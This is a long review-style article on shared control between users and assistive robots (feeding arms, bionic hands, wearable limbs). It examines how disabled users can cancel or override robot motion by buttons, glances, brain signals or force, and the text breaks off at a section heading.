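Software planned and carried out every arm movement in this study, even in the low-autonomy version, and a trial took about a minute and a half. One participant, who had access to an arm without automation, said it would take him about 45 minutes to bring himself a single piece of fruit with it. The results therefore concern who makes a few choices during each bite and don't show that people would rather steer the arm themselves.

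Participants were fairly tolerant of mistakes. On average, they would accept the robot failing to pick up the food about 30% of the time and failing to bring it to the mouth about 25% of the time. None noticed the deliberate timing error, a five-second delay. One man suggested that the robot work by itself until something went wrong and then ask him how to proceed.

Several of the same researchers later worked with Nanavati on the feeding robot that people used in a cafeteria, in offices and at home. This team let users change the level of autonomy during the meal instead of looking for the best level. The man who used the robot at home sometimes let it move the fork above the food, then paused it and steered from there himself. He said it would have frustrated him to watch the robot repeat a failing attempt with no way to take over.

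The first part of that work tested the robot with six users outside the laboratory. Each user's median time per bite was between 1 minute and 2 minutes 26 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Five of the six still reported a workload below the NASA-TLX average. As a group, the six users rated the robot above their caregivers for control over the meal and for independence, although caregivers are faster, better at picking up food, and about as autonomous as a feeding system can be.

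### A dial for the robot's share

Another approach is to let users set the amount of help. *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016) reports a study in which 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjusted how a robotic arm shared control with them. All 17 settled on a setting. According to Collier and colleagues, the settings they chose did not give the best performance, even though they had tried the one that did.

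Collier and colleagues went further and let users set the robot's share, called *a* in the blending formula, anywhere from 0 to 1 by turning a dial during a movement. Their 24 participants, most of them under 30, came from a university research pool. They used a joystick to bring a seven-jointed robot arm to an object. The arm moved only while they used the joystick, and mostly at the speed they chose, so the dial controlled only how strongly the software steered the arm towards the object. Each task had a single target, so the robot never helped with the wrong one.

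In the first part of the study, the researchers hid the dial and set the robot's share themselves. As the share rose, the gripper took a shorter path and people reported less agency. Agency and path length had a correlation of 0.52, but the robot's share affects both, so this doesn't mean that longer paths make people feel more in control. Some trials combined a high share with a nearly direct path and an agency score above neutral, so the trade-off is not absolute.

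The study also suggests a way for a robot to estimate agency while it works, which is to measure the angle between the direction the user commands and the direction the arm takes. Suppose the user pushes straight ahead, the target lies 40 degrees to the left, and both commands have the same speed. The arm's direction then differs from the user's by these amounts:

| Robot's share | Difference from the user's command |
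|---|---|
| 0 | 0° |
| 0.25 | 10° |
| 0.5 | 20° |
| 0.75 | 30° |
| 1 | 40° |

If the user had pushed straight towards the target, the difference would be zero at every setting. In this kind of blending, help disturbs the user only when it changes what they asked for. This is a problem for any robot that reduces its share of control as the angle grows, because the angle is also large when the user steers badly and needs help. Collier and colleagues propose the angle as a measure of only one part of agency, the immediate feeling of it.

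In the second part, participants could set the dial as they liked over eight trials each. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54% of the 192 trials, around 1 in about 20%, and at 0 in 5%. The dial started at 0.5 every time, so these results may not reflect a preference for equal shares. In two-thirds of trials, participants didn't change the setting during the movement, and only 30 trials included a change large enough for people to notice. Collier and colleagues suspect that using the dial took too much attention. The default therefore matters a great deal, since many users will keep it even when they only have to turn a dial to change it. Someone who controls everything through a single switch would have even more reason to leave it alone.

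### Prosthetic hands that finish the grasp

The case for automation looks stronger in prosthetic hands. In 2019, engineers at EPFL in Switzerland combined a user's commands with software that closed the fingers once sensors on the hand touched an object (*A smart artificial hand for amputees merges user and robotic control*). They were still testing the system on a separate robotic hand. People who have lost a hand have since used the Utah bionic hand, which has sensing fingertips and works on a similar idea.

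Four people with amputations below the elbow used the Utah hand in a trial led by Marshall Trout and published in December 2025. Nine people with intact hands also took part. With the software's help, the amputees could reliably pick up a cup and pretend to drink from it. Without it, Trout told Michigan Public, they "crushed it or dropped it every single time". The gain was smaller on another test, in which people moved a fragile object without breaking it. According to an online summary of the journal article, *Shared human-machine control of an intelligent bionic hand improves grasping*, the success rate was about 59% without shared control and 89% with it, and the amputees' average grip force fell from 14.9 to 9.7 newtons.

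The University of Utah's *ECE engineers give a bionic hand a mind of its own* (2025) also reports a lower mental burden, but the evidence for that is weaker. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that shared control made people only 0.06 seconds faster at responding to a signal while they held an object. Another pointed out that two of the four amputees normally used body-powered prostheses, which don't run on muscle signals. Those two were probably less used to controlling a bionic hand unaided than most potential buyers would be.

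Practice could also narrow the gap. Between the first and last blocks of trials, people became more successful at moving the fragile object when they controlled the hand alone, but they did not improve on any of the measured tasks under shared control. In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers acknowledged that shared control might help long-term learning by freeing up people's attention, or hinder it by adding a hidden influence on the hand that users have to account for.

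All of these benefits depend on the software wanting the same grasp as the user. Mouchoux, Bravo-Cabrera and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Shared Control Modalities on Performance and Usability of Semi-autonomous Prostheses*, tested what happens when it doesn't. Ten able-bodied people wore a prosthetic hand on the forearm and reached for a box or a cylinder while pressing a button whenever they heard a beep. The software turned the wrist to the correct angle, or to one that was wrong by 30 or 60 degrees. The researchers compared three ways of combining the two sets of commands:

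- Sequential: any command from the user switched the automation off completely, and it came back 1.5 seconds after the user stopped.
- Continuous: the automation released only the joint the user was moving and kept control of the others.
- Simultaneous: the automation worked only while the user was moving some joint, and then it moved the others.

When the software chose the right angle, all three schemes were faster than manual control and required less input and physical effort from the user. Reaction times to the beeps were about the same as with manual control, so the automation did not measurably reduce the attention the task required. When the angle was wrong by 60 degrees, all three schemes were slower than manual control. The errors added 3.1 seconds to the task under the sequential scheme, 6.3 under the simultaneous one and 9.1 under the continuous one.

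The sequential scheme held up best because a single correction from the user stopped the automation. In the simultaneous scheme, the software could move a corrected joint back as soon as the user turned to another. People might therefore accept quite a lot of automation in a prosthetic hand, as long as their own command stops it immediately.

Another reason to expect more tolerance here is that few people consciously choose how each finger settles around a cup, or expect to. If agency depends on the match between what people expect and what happens, fingers that close gently on contact may reduce it very little. A feeding robot that moves a fork towards someone's face at a moment they didn't choose is much more likely to cause a mismatch.

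### Where a wearable arm may go

In *SRL Proxemics*, Zhou, Takashita and colleagues (2026) asked how these preferences vary across the body. Proxemics is the study of how people use the space around them. Eighteen participants each wore two supernumerary robotic limbs (SRLs), which were seven-jointed arms mounted on the back. A hidden operator moved the arms with a rod so that participants could react to seemingly autonomous behaviour that no current controller could reliably produce.

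Participants passed cups to and from the arms, sometimes across the front of the body, and worked with the arms to sort 20 packages into two containers. They did this once under a fixed script and once under rules they had written themselves, with half the group starting on each. To write the rules, they watched the arms carry out a movement, criticised it, and had the operator change it until they were happy. The researchers also recorded what participants said about each part of their bodies. Most wanted something like this:

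| Part of the wearer's body | Preferred distance | Conditions | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and face | An arm's length | Closer only if the wearer asks, if at all | 17 of 18 |
| Torso and waist | About a palm's width | Brief movements the wearer expects | 13 of 18 |
| Upper arm | About a fist's width | Slow, indirect and clearly signalled | 10 of 18 |
| Hands and forearms | Very close, with brief touches allowed | In view and part of the task | 15 of 18 |
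| Back | An arm's length | A soft sound to show where the arm is | 14 of 18 |

Participants said that a knock to the wearer's elbow would make them flinch, and most treated it as off limits, unlike the rest of the arm. Thirteen people showed little concern about the neck, yet the paper's final guidelines put it in the most protected group, along with the face. That may be sensible for safety, but it doesn't follow from what participants said.

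Participants cared about being able to stop the arm as well as how close it came. The paper's body map includes a category of places that the arm may enter "only if I can stop it instantly", between those where it should stay an arm's length away and those where it may come close. One participant accepted an approach to the face during a handover because they had asked for it and could stop it. The guidelines similarly allow an arm to come closer to the upper torso briefly while the wearer is busy, as long as the wearer can cancel the action.

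Participants also gave different parts of the robotic arm different amounts of freedom. Sixteen would let the hand grasp, line up and pass objects with little instruction, and fifteen accepted small adjustments by the wrist. But 12 wanted the elbow to move only when necessary, such as to avoid a collision, because it passed close to their ribs. Participants were split on the shoulder, and some would let it reposition the arm if the robot warned them first.

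Taken literally, these wishes conflict. In an arm built like a human one, the distance between shoulder and wrist depends on how far the elbow bends, so the hand can't reach for a cup while the elbow stays still. An arm with seven joints partly solves this. Placing and turning the hand uses six degrees of freedom, and the seventh lets the elbow swing while the hand stays still. The software could use that freedom to keep the elbow away from the ribs, which is probably what participants wanted.

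### What the trust scores measure

Trust was higher under participants' own rules, with a median of 5.42 out of 7 compared with 4.18 under the script. Distrust was lower, at 2.06 compared with 2.96. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when excitement or alarm makes people sweat slightly. As the arms approached, the median response was 0.25 under participants' own rules and 0.85 under the script, on a standardised scale with no units. Responses did not differ significantly while the arms handed things over, held them or withdrew. People seem to react most strongly as the arms approach, so a warning or pause would help most then.

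Participants also felt safer and reported more agency when the arms followed rules they had set themselves. They rated the scripted arms as more intelligent, but not more trustworthy.

The two conditions differed in more than autonomy, so these results do not show that less autonomy produces more trust. The script included planned errors, such as short delays, small jerks and frozen joints. Participants had not chosen the script's movements, but they had watched, adjusted and approved the movements their own rules produced. Someone could also write a rule that gave the robot's hand a great deal of freedom. The improvement might come from fewer surprises, smoother motion, or the satisfaction of having written the rules. A study could separate these explanations by giving each participant a stranger's rules, with the same number of planned errors, and comparing the results with those from the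 participant's own rules.

The participants were also young, with an average age of about 28, and used to technology. Each took part in a single session of about an hour. None of them needed the robot arms to eat or drink. People who do need them must let the robot come closer than arm's length to their face, so the distances in the table are a poor guide for feeding robots. The participants' wish to start and stop the robot's approach may well carry over to these users.

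### A stop button that nobody pressed

All 18 participants had a stop button within reach on the table, and none pressed it. Several said afterwards that some approaches felt too close or "a bit scary", but they had not pressed the button because the arms did not seem out of control.

If comfort were measured by counting stops, these approaches would therefore have scored perfectly. People seem to have reserved the button for danger rather than discomfort. Their hands were also often busy, and pressing the button would have ended the trial in front of the researchers. They might have pressed a milder control that meant "not so close" much more often in response to the same movements.

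Zero presses from 18 people is weak evidence, even about alarm. If 15% of users would press the button in such a session, a group of 18 would still produce no presses about one time in twenty. A high count could also mislead, because a robot with an easy, harmless pause will probably be stopped more often than one whose button ends the session, though its users may be more comfortable.

This matters outside the laboratory because a start-and-veto robot continues unless the user stops it. If its software also learned to treat every uncancelled approach as one the user liked, the robot would repeat approaches that had frightened people. Skin conductance and interviews revealed reactions that stop-button use did not, though a jump in skin conductance doesn't distinguish fear from surprise.

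### Do users simply want control?

Some users want control and will spend extra time and effort to have it, but several factors complicate generalizing from the studies so far to all users.

How much independent action users want depends partly on the task. In a 2016 comparison, *Assistive Robotic Manipulation Performance Evaluation between Manual and Semi-Autonomous Control*, users were significantly faster with a semi-autonomous arm on jobs that needed fine movement, such as turning a knob or picking up a ball. In another 2016 study, *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, two people with tetraplegia controlled an arm with brain signals. Their movements were more accurate with shared control, and they found them less difficult. Someone who keeps dropping a cup under manual control gets little sense of agency from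 it. Context also changes what people want. Nanavati and colleagues' home user enjoyed feeding himself at dinner, but at breakfast he felt that he should be working and found the process slow.

Severity of impairment seems likely to influence how much autonomy users want a robot to have, but the feeding study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues was too small to show whether it does. The six people with more severe impairments gave significantly higher scores than the other four on questions about control and effort. This shows that they liked the robot more in general, not that they wanted more autonomy, because the comparison combined every version of the robot, including the one that left the most decisions to the user. There was no significant interaction between impairment and autonomy level. One of the six, a man with an injury at the very top of his neck, wanted to give a single command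 and have the robot decide everything else except its speed.

Researchers have done little to test the effects of fatigue, since most of these sessions lasted an hour or two. The best evidence is indirect. Eight of the 18 people who wore the robotic arms would let them closer to the torso when their hands were full. Nanavati and colleagues' home user reduced the tiring work of steering to one button, which let him keep control with less effort. A tired user who asks for help may want the same thing, and if so, a better interface would help them as much as more autonomy would.

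Practice helps people more when they have manual control, at least at first. Kim and colleagues' manual users caught up on speed within three weeks, and people using the Utah hand improved at the fragile-object test only when they controlled it alone. An hour-long trial will therefore tend to exaggerate how much time automation saves. But people also learn with practice what the automation can do, and they may enjoy steering less once it becomes a chore at every meal. None of these comparisons lasted long enough to show which effect is larger.

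### One setting or many

Users always know what to expect from a device with a single autonomy level, but one level fits poorly with the preferences they describe. The same wearer may welcome a robotic hand that grasps objects by itself near their own hands but not want it to move by itself near their face. Levels that depend on the part of the body, the phase of the task and the person would suit users better, although each extra setting is something else to learn and adjust.

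The dial study suggests that few people will adjust such settings during a movement. Designers can avoid much of the need for this by setting defaults that users can change beforehand. Nanavati and colleagues' home user was happy to adjust the arm's resting position and test the result, and called the amount of choice "the sweet spot". But when the researchers showed him how the software modelled obstacles around his chair, he told them to automate it completely.

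For the arm with the tea, this might mean that software always keeps the cup level and plans a path around the wheelchair. One command would bring the cup to arm's length from the face, where the arm would wait. Holding a button for the rest of the way would be tiring, since 60 centimetres takes 13 seconds at the EXOTIC arm frame's speed of 4.5 centimetres per second. A second command could bring the cup closer, so that the user has to hold the button only for the last 10 centimetres. Someone who finds the extra command annoying could turn it off, and someone who startles easily could slow the approach.

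The right setting also depends on how quickly the user can stop the arm. If wearers allow the arm into a space only when they can stop it instantly, any delay uses up some of the distance they wanted to keep. The muscle-sensing sleeves that a paralysed man used to steer a wheeled robot took up to 0.44 seconds to register a command. In that time, an arm moving at 20 centimetres per second would travel almost 9 centimetres, roughly the palm's width that people wanted around the torso. At 4.5 centimetres per second, it would travel about 2 centimetres. Even if two people wanted the same arm to act with the same independence, the one with the slower stop signal would need it to move more slowly or stay further away.

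## How a user signals cancel, and how reliably the signal gets through

When a wheelchair user starts coughing as an arm brings them a cup of tea, a cancel has to go through several steps before the cup stops. Each step takes time and can fail:

1. The user notices a reason to stop, decides to do so, and makes a movement such as pressing a button or glancing to one side. They may notice late or be unable to make the movement.
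2. A sensor picks up the movement, and software recognises it as a cancel. The software may miss it or take it for another command.
3. The controller tells the motors to stop. It may respond slowly, or give another command priority.
4. The motion ends. An arm needs some distance to slow down, and one carrying a full cup can't brake hard without spilling it.

Separate studies give rough figures for these times. In *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* (2026), people took 0.55 seconds on average to press a key in response to an expected signal. Yang and colleagues' muscle-sensing sleeves need up to 0.44 seconds to recognise a gesture. In *Enhancing brain-machine interface (BMI) control of a hand exoskeleton using electrooculography (EOG)* (2014), Witkowski, Cortese and colleagues put the delay between a brain signal and the exoskeleton's movement at about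 0.125 seconds.

If one device had all three delays, 1.1 seconds would pass before the arm began to brake. At 0.2 metres per second, the cup would travel 22 centimetres in that time, and braking at 1 metre per second squared would add another 2 centimetres. This leaves out the time the user takes to notice that something is wrong, which could be the longest delay if they are talking to someone.

### Which signals a user can give

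The choice of signal depends first on what the user can still move, and then on what they are likely to be doing when they need to cancel.

| Channel | Who can use it | What can block it or set it off by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Button or switch | People with one dependable movement, such as of a finger or the chin | Busy hands, a spasm, a button out of reach |
| Voice | People who can speak clearly | Chewing, coughing, conversation, a noisy room |
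| Head gesture | People who can control their neck | Coughing, a loose headset, nodding in conversation |
| Tongue | People who can control their tongue, including some with no movement below the neck | Food in the mouth, talking |
| Sip-and-puff | People who can control their breath through a tube | Coughing, laughing, drinking |
| Muscle signal | People with some remaining muscle activity | Fatigue, electrodes that have shifted, stray activity |
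| Eye movement | Many people with severe paralysis | Looking around, closed eyes, head movements |
| Brain response to errors | People whose responses are clear enough to detect | Weak signals, reasons for stopping that aren't robot errors |

Coughing is a good test of cancel signals because it can block several at once while giving the user a reason to cancel. Someone who is coughing can't speak or control their breath, and their head is shaking. A feeding robot that can be cancelled by voice, sip-and-puff or head gesture might therefore lose all three signals when its user chokes. A finger switch would probably still work, and so might an eye movement if the user kept their eyes open.

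Each channel also has its own trade-off between speed and false alarms. The tongue-controlled EXOTIC arm exoskeleton has a delay so that talking doesn't move it, but the same delay would slow down a cancel. Head gestures seem quick and natural, but wearers of the KTH robotic hand found them only moderately reliable. Muscle signals can be fast, but the people who need them often have conditions that tire their muscles early.

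However the user signals cancel, the robot has to accept it at any moment. Some brain-controlled devices accept commands only during set intervals, which makes the signals easier to interpret. Padfield, Camilleri and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control*, found that 54 of 66 papers on brain-controlled devices included results from systems that users could command at any time, while the other 12 reported only the interval method. If a device accepted a command once every five seconds, the software would process a cancel after an average delay of 2.5 seconds.

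### Glances and brain signals in an arm exoskeleton

Witkowski and colleagues point out that strokes and spinal cord injuries often leave eye movements intact. Electrooculography (EOG) can detect a sideways glance through electrodes beside the eyes, which pick up the change in voltage when the eyes turn. Electroencephalography (EEG) records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, including a change in rhythm over the motor areas when someone imagines moving a hand.

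Crea, Nann and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG ... exoskeleton control*, combined EEG and EOG signals. Seven able-bodied men used an exoskeleton on the right arm to drink from a cup, while a camera system tracked the cup. Looking right made the arm reach for the cup. Imagining closing the hand made the hand grip, and the arm then lifted the cup to the mouth without another command. Looking right again put the cup back, and imagining opening the hand released it. The user could cancel at any time by looking left, which reset the system to its initial state.

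| | Eye signals | Brain signals |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 94.3% | 64.7% |
| False alarm rate | 5.7% | 17.0% |
| Mean time to start a movement | 1.49 s | 2.75 s |
| Time by which 75% of movements had started | 1.9 s | 4.1 s |

The hit and false alarm rates come from 20 calibration trials per person, so 5.7% is at most eight trials across the group. For brain signals, the rates count short blocks of recording instead of whole commands. A user could keep imagining the movement until the software responded, so a hit rate of 64.7% doesn't mean that a third of the commands failed.

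A bigger limitation is that all these figures are for commands to start a movement, which participants gave in response to on-screen prompts. Crea and colleagues did not test how reliably a glance to the left stopped the arm. They called for later studies to test this, and said any brain-controlled device would need a veto because false detections were so common.

Catalán, Trigili and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid brain/neural interface and autonomous vision-guided whole-arm exoskeleton control*, tested a later version with ten people who had conditions such as stroke, brain injury or spinal cord injury. The participants used it to drink and pour, once with an exoskeleton and once with a separate robotic arm. With on-screen prompts, the median time to start a movement was 1.32 seconds for the exoskeleton and 1.87 seconds for the robotic arm.

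These medians include negative times, which Catalán and colleagues recorded when the signal was already active before the prompt. Without those trials, the exoskeleton's median was over 3 seconds. An early signal may help if the user is about to close their hand anyway, but on a cancel channel it would be a false alarm.

One participant gave up because of fatigue, and 55% agreed that control of the exoskeleton was reliable and practical. Catalán and colleagues describe the leftward glance as a way to undo the choice of an object before the arm moves. They report no miss or false alarm rates for it, so their study doesn't fill the gap left by Crea and colleagues.

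### Tests of the stopping glance

Two other experiments with related systems did measure stopping. Witkowski and colleagues had 12 healthy people control a hand exoskeleton by imagining a grasp. In trials marked by a red square, they were supposed to keep it still. With brain signals alone, the exoskeleton closed more than a quarter of the way in 45.9% of these trials. When participants could also interrupt it by glancing to either side, the rate fell to 10.1%.

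This is good evidence that people can use a glance to stop a real device that is moving against their wishes. A full closing took five seconds, so participants had 1.25 seconds from the start of movement before the device was a quarter closed. But they used the glance in about 61% of trials, so they expected to need it and had plenty of practice. Someone who cancels once a week would probably be slower.

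Nann, Peekhaus and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility and Safety of Bilateral Hybrid EEG/EOG Brain/Neural–Machine Interaction*, measured how quickly people could use a glance to stop two hand exoskeletons, shown on a screen, from closing. When told to stop them, eight healthy participants took 0.92 seconds on average, and four participants with tetraplegia took 0.78 seconds.

The second group's advantage may come from how they were tested. Healthy participants were told to stop at unpredictable points among other tasks, whereas the participants with tetraplegia practised stopping in a separate sequence that used only eye movements. One of those four took 1.47 seconds on average and sometimes more than two, by which time the hand would have closed completely. He was the only one who said he would not want to use the system in real life.

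The most recent trial used a physical hand exoskeleton with five stroke survivors. Colucci, Vermehren and colleagues (2025) report in *Hybrid Brain/Neural Exoskeleton Enables Bimanual ADL Training in Routine Stroke Rehabilitation* that the software recognised 100% of eye signals, with an average response time of 0.74 seconds, and 83% of brain signals, with an average of 1.65 seconds. All five completed ten two-handed tasks in their first session.

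The perfect score again comes from calibration, with as few as five trials of each kind per person. If there were 25 glances in total, a system that misses one in ten would still have about a 7% chance of a perfect score. The times aren't directly comparable with Crea and colleagues' because Colucci and colleagues stopped timing when the signal reached half its maximum.

Brain signals are less reliable for stopping. *Engineering Neural Interface Materials for Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a leg exoskeleton that used EEG to detect when its wearer wanted to start or stop walking. It succeeded in fewer than 65% of stops. Results also tend to be worse when software has to find the signal in a continuous recording. *Pseudo-Online BMI Based on EEG to Detect the Appearance of Sudden Obstacles* (2019) describes earlier attempts to detect when a walker wanted to stop for an obstacle.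 Accuracy fell from 80% to 30% when the software was no longer given the part of the recording that contained the signal.

### Detecting that the user has seen a mistake

A robot might not need a deliberate cancel signal from its user if it could detect the user's reaction to an error. When people notice a mistake, including one made by a machine, their brain activity changes in a characteristic way, called an error-related potential, that EEG can detect.

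In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control*, Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019) had 15 able-bodied people steer a robotic arm towards a target with their hand. In 30% of trials, the participant suddenly lost control and the arm rose 5 centimetres. If the software detected the participant's brain response to the error, the arm came back down and the participant regained control.

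The software detected the response in 70% of these trials, usually within a second. It raised no false alarm in 86.8% of the trials where nothing went wrong, but those trials lasted only two seconds on average. If false alarms were equally likely in every two-second stretch, about half of all ten-second approaches to the mouth would include at least one.

Reliability also varies a great deal from person to person. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017) reports an average accuracy of 90% with a real robot, with individual scores from 73% to 98%. *Feel Your Reach* (2022) reports that eight people with spinal cord injuries who later tried Lopes-Dias and colleagues' method had weaker responses on average, and more varied ones, than a comparison group.

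Even a perfect detector of the brain's error response would miss some cancels, because users sometimes want to stop a robot that has made no mistake. If a user starts coughing while an arm is bringing the tea they asked for, their brain may produce no error response. Detecting this response works better as a second channel for sudden robot mistakes than as the main way to cancel.

### How far the cup travels

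The distance a robot covers before it responds is its speed multiplied by the delay. Suppose the arm with the tea moves at 0.2 metres per second, and a leftward glance takes as long to register as Crea and colleagues' rightward one:

0.2 m/s × 1.49 s = 0.30 m

Suppose another user rests a finger on a button and needs 0.4 seconds to press it:

0.2 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.08 m

Both examples ignore braking and the time needed to notice a problem. The button figure is also optimistic, since people in the 2026 study took 0.55 seconds to press a key, which would give 11 centimetres. With Nann and colleagues' averages, a glance would give 16 to 18 centimetres. The button is still better, but by much less than in the first two results.

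Average delays also don't show the slowest commands, which matter most. In Crea and colleagues' study, a quarter of the eye commands took longer than 1.9 seconds to register, and the cup would have moved 38 centimetres in that time. If the user started coughing when the cup was 30 centimetres away, a cancel that slow would arrive too late.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a cancel that the robot fails to detect, and a false alarm is one that it detects when the user gave none. Making the software more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. How badly depends on how clearly the signal stands out, which Crea and colleagues measured with a sensitivity index:

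d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

Z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, and a higher d′ means the signal is easier to tell apart from rest. The average d′ was 3.63 for eye signals and 1.43 for brain signals. If the brain signals follow bell curves of equal width, software that misses only 5% of the blocks in which someone imagined a movement would also respond to nearly 60% of the blocks in which they were resting.

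Another way to reduce misses is to add a second channel. Suppose two channels each miss 5.7% of cancels and raise false alarms 5.7% of the time, like the eye signals in Crea and colleagues' study. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that either channel can cancel. The robot then misses a cancel only if both channels do:

Misses: 0.057 × 0.057 = 0.003, or 0.3%

It avoids a false alarm only if both channels stay quiet:

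False alarms: 1 − (0.943 × 0.943) = 0.11, or 11%

A user might take 20 sips and want to cancel one. If each channel has one chance of a false alarm on each of the other 19 sips, a single channel would produce about one false cancel, and two channels would produce about two. With two channels, roughly two-thirds of the cancels the arm obeyed would be false. Many users would accept that if each false cancel delayed them by a few seconds, but some would switch the second channel off.

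The calculation depends heavily on the two channels failing independently. Suppose that 2% of cancels happen during a coughing fit that blocks both channels, while each channel's overall miss rate stays at 5.7%. The combined miss rate is then about 2.1%, about seven times the rate for independent failures. A second channel is therefore most useful when the things that block the first don't also block it. A finger switch and an eye signal make a better pair than voice and sip-and-puff, even if voice and sip-and-puff each work well in a quiet laboratory.

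Requiring both channels to agree raises misses to 11% and lowers false alarms to 0.3%. That makes it a bad rule for cancelling but a good one for starting a movement near someone's face. *Design and Optimization of an EEG-Based Brain Machine Interface (BMI)* (2016) describes an arm exoskeleton for stroke patients that substantially reduced false starts by using muscle activity to confirm the apparent intent to move in their brain signals.

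### Why stopping a robot takes longer than stopping your own arm

People can cancel their own movements surprisingly late. Psychologists study this with the stop-signal task, in which participants respond to a cue unless a second signal tells them not to. A successful stop leaves no movement to time, so researchers estimate stopping time from how often people fail to stop at different delays between the cue and the stop signal. In the 2026 study, the estimate was 0.23 seconds, less than half the time participants needed for an ordinary key press.

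*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (2016) describes another experiment, which looked for the last moment at which people can change their minds. Ten participants tried to press a button on the floor with one foot while a light was green. A computer monitored their EEG for the readiness potential, a slow change that can begin more than a second before a voluntary movement, and was programmed to turn the light red before they pressed. When the light changed more than about 0.2 seconds before the leg muscles became active, participants could stay still. When it changed later than that, they started to move anyway, though they sometimes stopped before reaching the button.

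The 0.2-second limit, which researchers call the point of no return, varies from one movement to the next. *Probing for Intentions* cites another estimate, 0.13 seconds. After the point of no return, people can't prevent a movement from starting, but they can still cut it short once it has begun.

A user gets no such early warning when the robot misreads a signal and moves by itself. They have no plan of their own to cancel, and they find out only when they see or feel the movement. Crea and colleagues note that the brain's response to an error usually comes about 0.3 seconds after the person detects it, which is already longer than the 0.2-second window. To stop the robot, the user then has to prepare a new movement, such as a glance, and the interface has to recognise it.

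A user who changes their mind takes 0.23 seconds to stop their own response, and a hand moving at 0.2 metres per second would travel about 5 centimetres in that time. A robot moving at the same speed would travel about 30 centimetres if it waited for a 1.49-second glance before stopping.

If a robotic arm started moving as soon as it detected a readiness potential, an early brain signal that precedes movement, it would respond faster, but it might start while the user could still decide not to move. For this reason, *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* advises against using the signal to trigger any critical action.

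### Designing around a slow cancel

The safest way to deal with a slow cancel is to slow the robot. Its maximum speed should be the distance it has to spare divided by the longest time the user is likely to need to stop it, including time to notice the problem and time for the robot to brake. With 10 centimetres to spare and 2.5 seconds to stop, the limit would be 4 centimetres per second. That is close to the EXOTIC's 4.5 centimetres per second, so such speeds are tolerable over short distances, though tedious for a whole reach. If a user can cancel with either a quick button or a slow glance, the limit should be based on the glance wherever they might have to rely on it.

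A robot that pauses before a sensitive area such as the face can move faster elsewhere. If the arm waits there for a new command, a missed cancel does no harm because the arm stays still anyway. A timed pause is less safe but requires no extra command. A three-second pause would leave time for two glances of average length, which would reduce missed cancels from 5.7% to 0.3% if the second attempt were independent of the first. It would also add a minute to a drink taken in 20 sips.

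Cancel should have a signal that no other command uses. In Colucci and colleagues' exoskeleton, the same glance turns on brain control, stops the hand while it is closing, and opens it once it has closed. A user who tries to stop the hand a moment too late will therefore open it and may drop what they are holding. Nann and colleagues' system has a similar problem, because a glance of less than a second stops the hand and a longer one selects which hand to control. A frightened user who looks away for too long could give the wrong command.

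This rule is hard to follow for people who can produce only two or three distinct signals, since reserving one for cancel leaves only one or two for everything else. Using a double glance for cancel would free the single glance for another command, but it would take longer and fail more often. If each glance has a 94.3% chance of registering, both will register only 89% of the time. It would probably be better to use the single glance for cancel and the double glance for a command that can wait.

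The robot should also confirm a cancel as soon as it detects one. Nann and colleagues used different sounds for short and long glances, and Colucci and colleagues used a coloured light to show the exoskeleton's state. Without confirmation, a user whose arm is still moving can't tell whether the robot has missed the signal or is already braking. A sound works better than a light for someone who has just looked away to give the signal.

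Designers should test cancelling with tired users. Crea and colleagues calibrated their system once, at the start of a single session, and most of the later figures come from fresh participants. But a user is more likely to choke, lose concentration or produce a weak signal at the end of a long meal. If cancelling takes half a second longer by then, the speed limit should be low enough from the start to allow for that delay.

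### What a trial of cancel reliability would measure

A convincing trial would use a real robot and people who need it, and would measure the time from the event that gives the user a reason to stop until the robot is still. Timing each step separately would show where to reduce the delay. The trial would also need a deadline for the cancel, because one that registers after the robot has brought a cup to the user's mouth is effectively a miss.

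Researchers should count false alarms per hour of use, including time users spend talking, chewing and looking around. A rate per trial can mislead. For example, Lopes-Dias and colleagues reported false alarms in 13.2% of two-second trials, which is about four a minute. Researchers should report the slowest cancels and the worst results for individual users alongside the averages, and repeat the tests over several days and when users are tired.

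The hardest part would be getting participants to cancel as they would in real use. Participants who see prompts on a screen know when to act, and those who see frequent robot errors learn to be ready. Waiting for people to cancel unprompted could take very long, since none of the 18 people who wore two robotic arms in an hour-long study pressed the stop button. A reasonable compromise would be to stage rare surprises during ordinary tasks, such as an arm that heads for the wrong object, and to ask participants afterwards about any moment when they wanted to stop the robot but didn't.

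Such a trial would have to be large. To be 95% confident that a channel misses fewer than 1% of cancels, researchers would need about 300 cancels in a row without a miss, spread over many users, or about 300 hour-long sessions with one surprise in each. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% would take about 60 cancels without a miss. That is more realistic for a first study, but still far more than anyone has reported for the leftward glance on the arm exoskeleton.

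## Overriding the robot by force

A wheelchair user who starts coughing as a robot arm brings them tea could push the cup away. A push acts on the arm before any software has recognised it, whereas a sideways glance took about 1.5 seconds to register in one arm exoskeleton. A push also has a direction, so it can redirect the arm as well as stop it. But it works only if the arm gives way and the user is strong enough to push it.

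### Making an arm give way

A joint is backdrivable if a person can move it by pushing against its motor. Gearboxes make this harder because they multiply the motor's friction as well as its torque. If a motor with 0.05 newton-metres of friction drives a joint through a 100:1 gearbox, turning the joint from outside takes at least 5 newton-metres, or 10 newtons from a hand pushing half a metre from the joint. With a 300:1 gearbox, the hand must push with at least 30 newtons, about the weight of three litres of water.

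If a joint is too stiff to move by hand, admittance control lets a sensor measure the user's push and the motor move the joint in the same direction. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (Lippi, Gillini and colleagues, 2021) applies this to a Kinova Jaco2 arm, which responds to a deliberate push like a weight moving through thick liquid. The resistance grows with speed, so a steady push produces a steady speed. If the resistance were 50 newtons for each metre per second, a steady 10-newton push would move the arm at 0.2 metres per second.

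### A virtual spring

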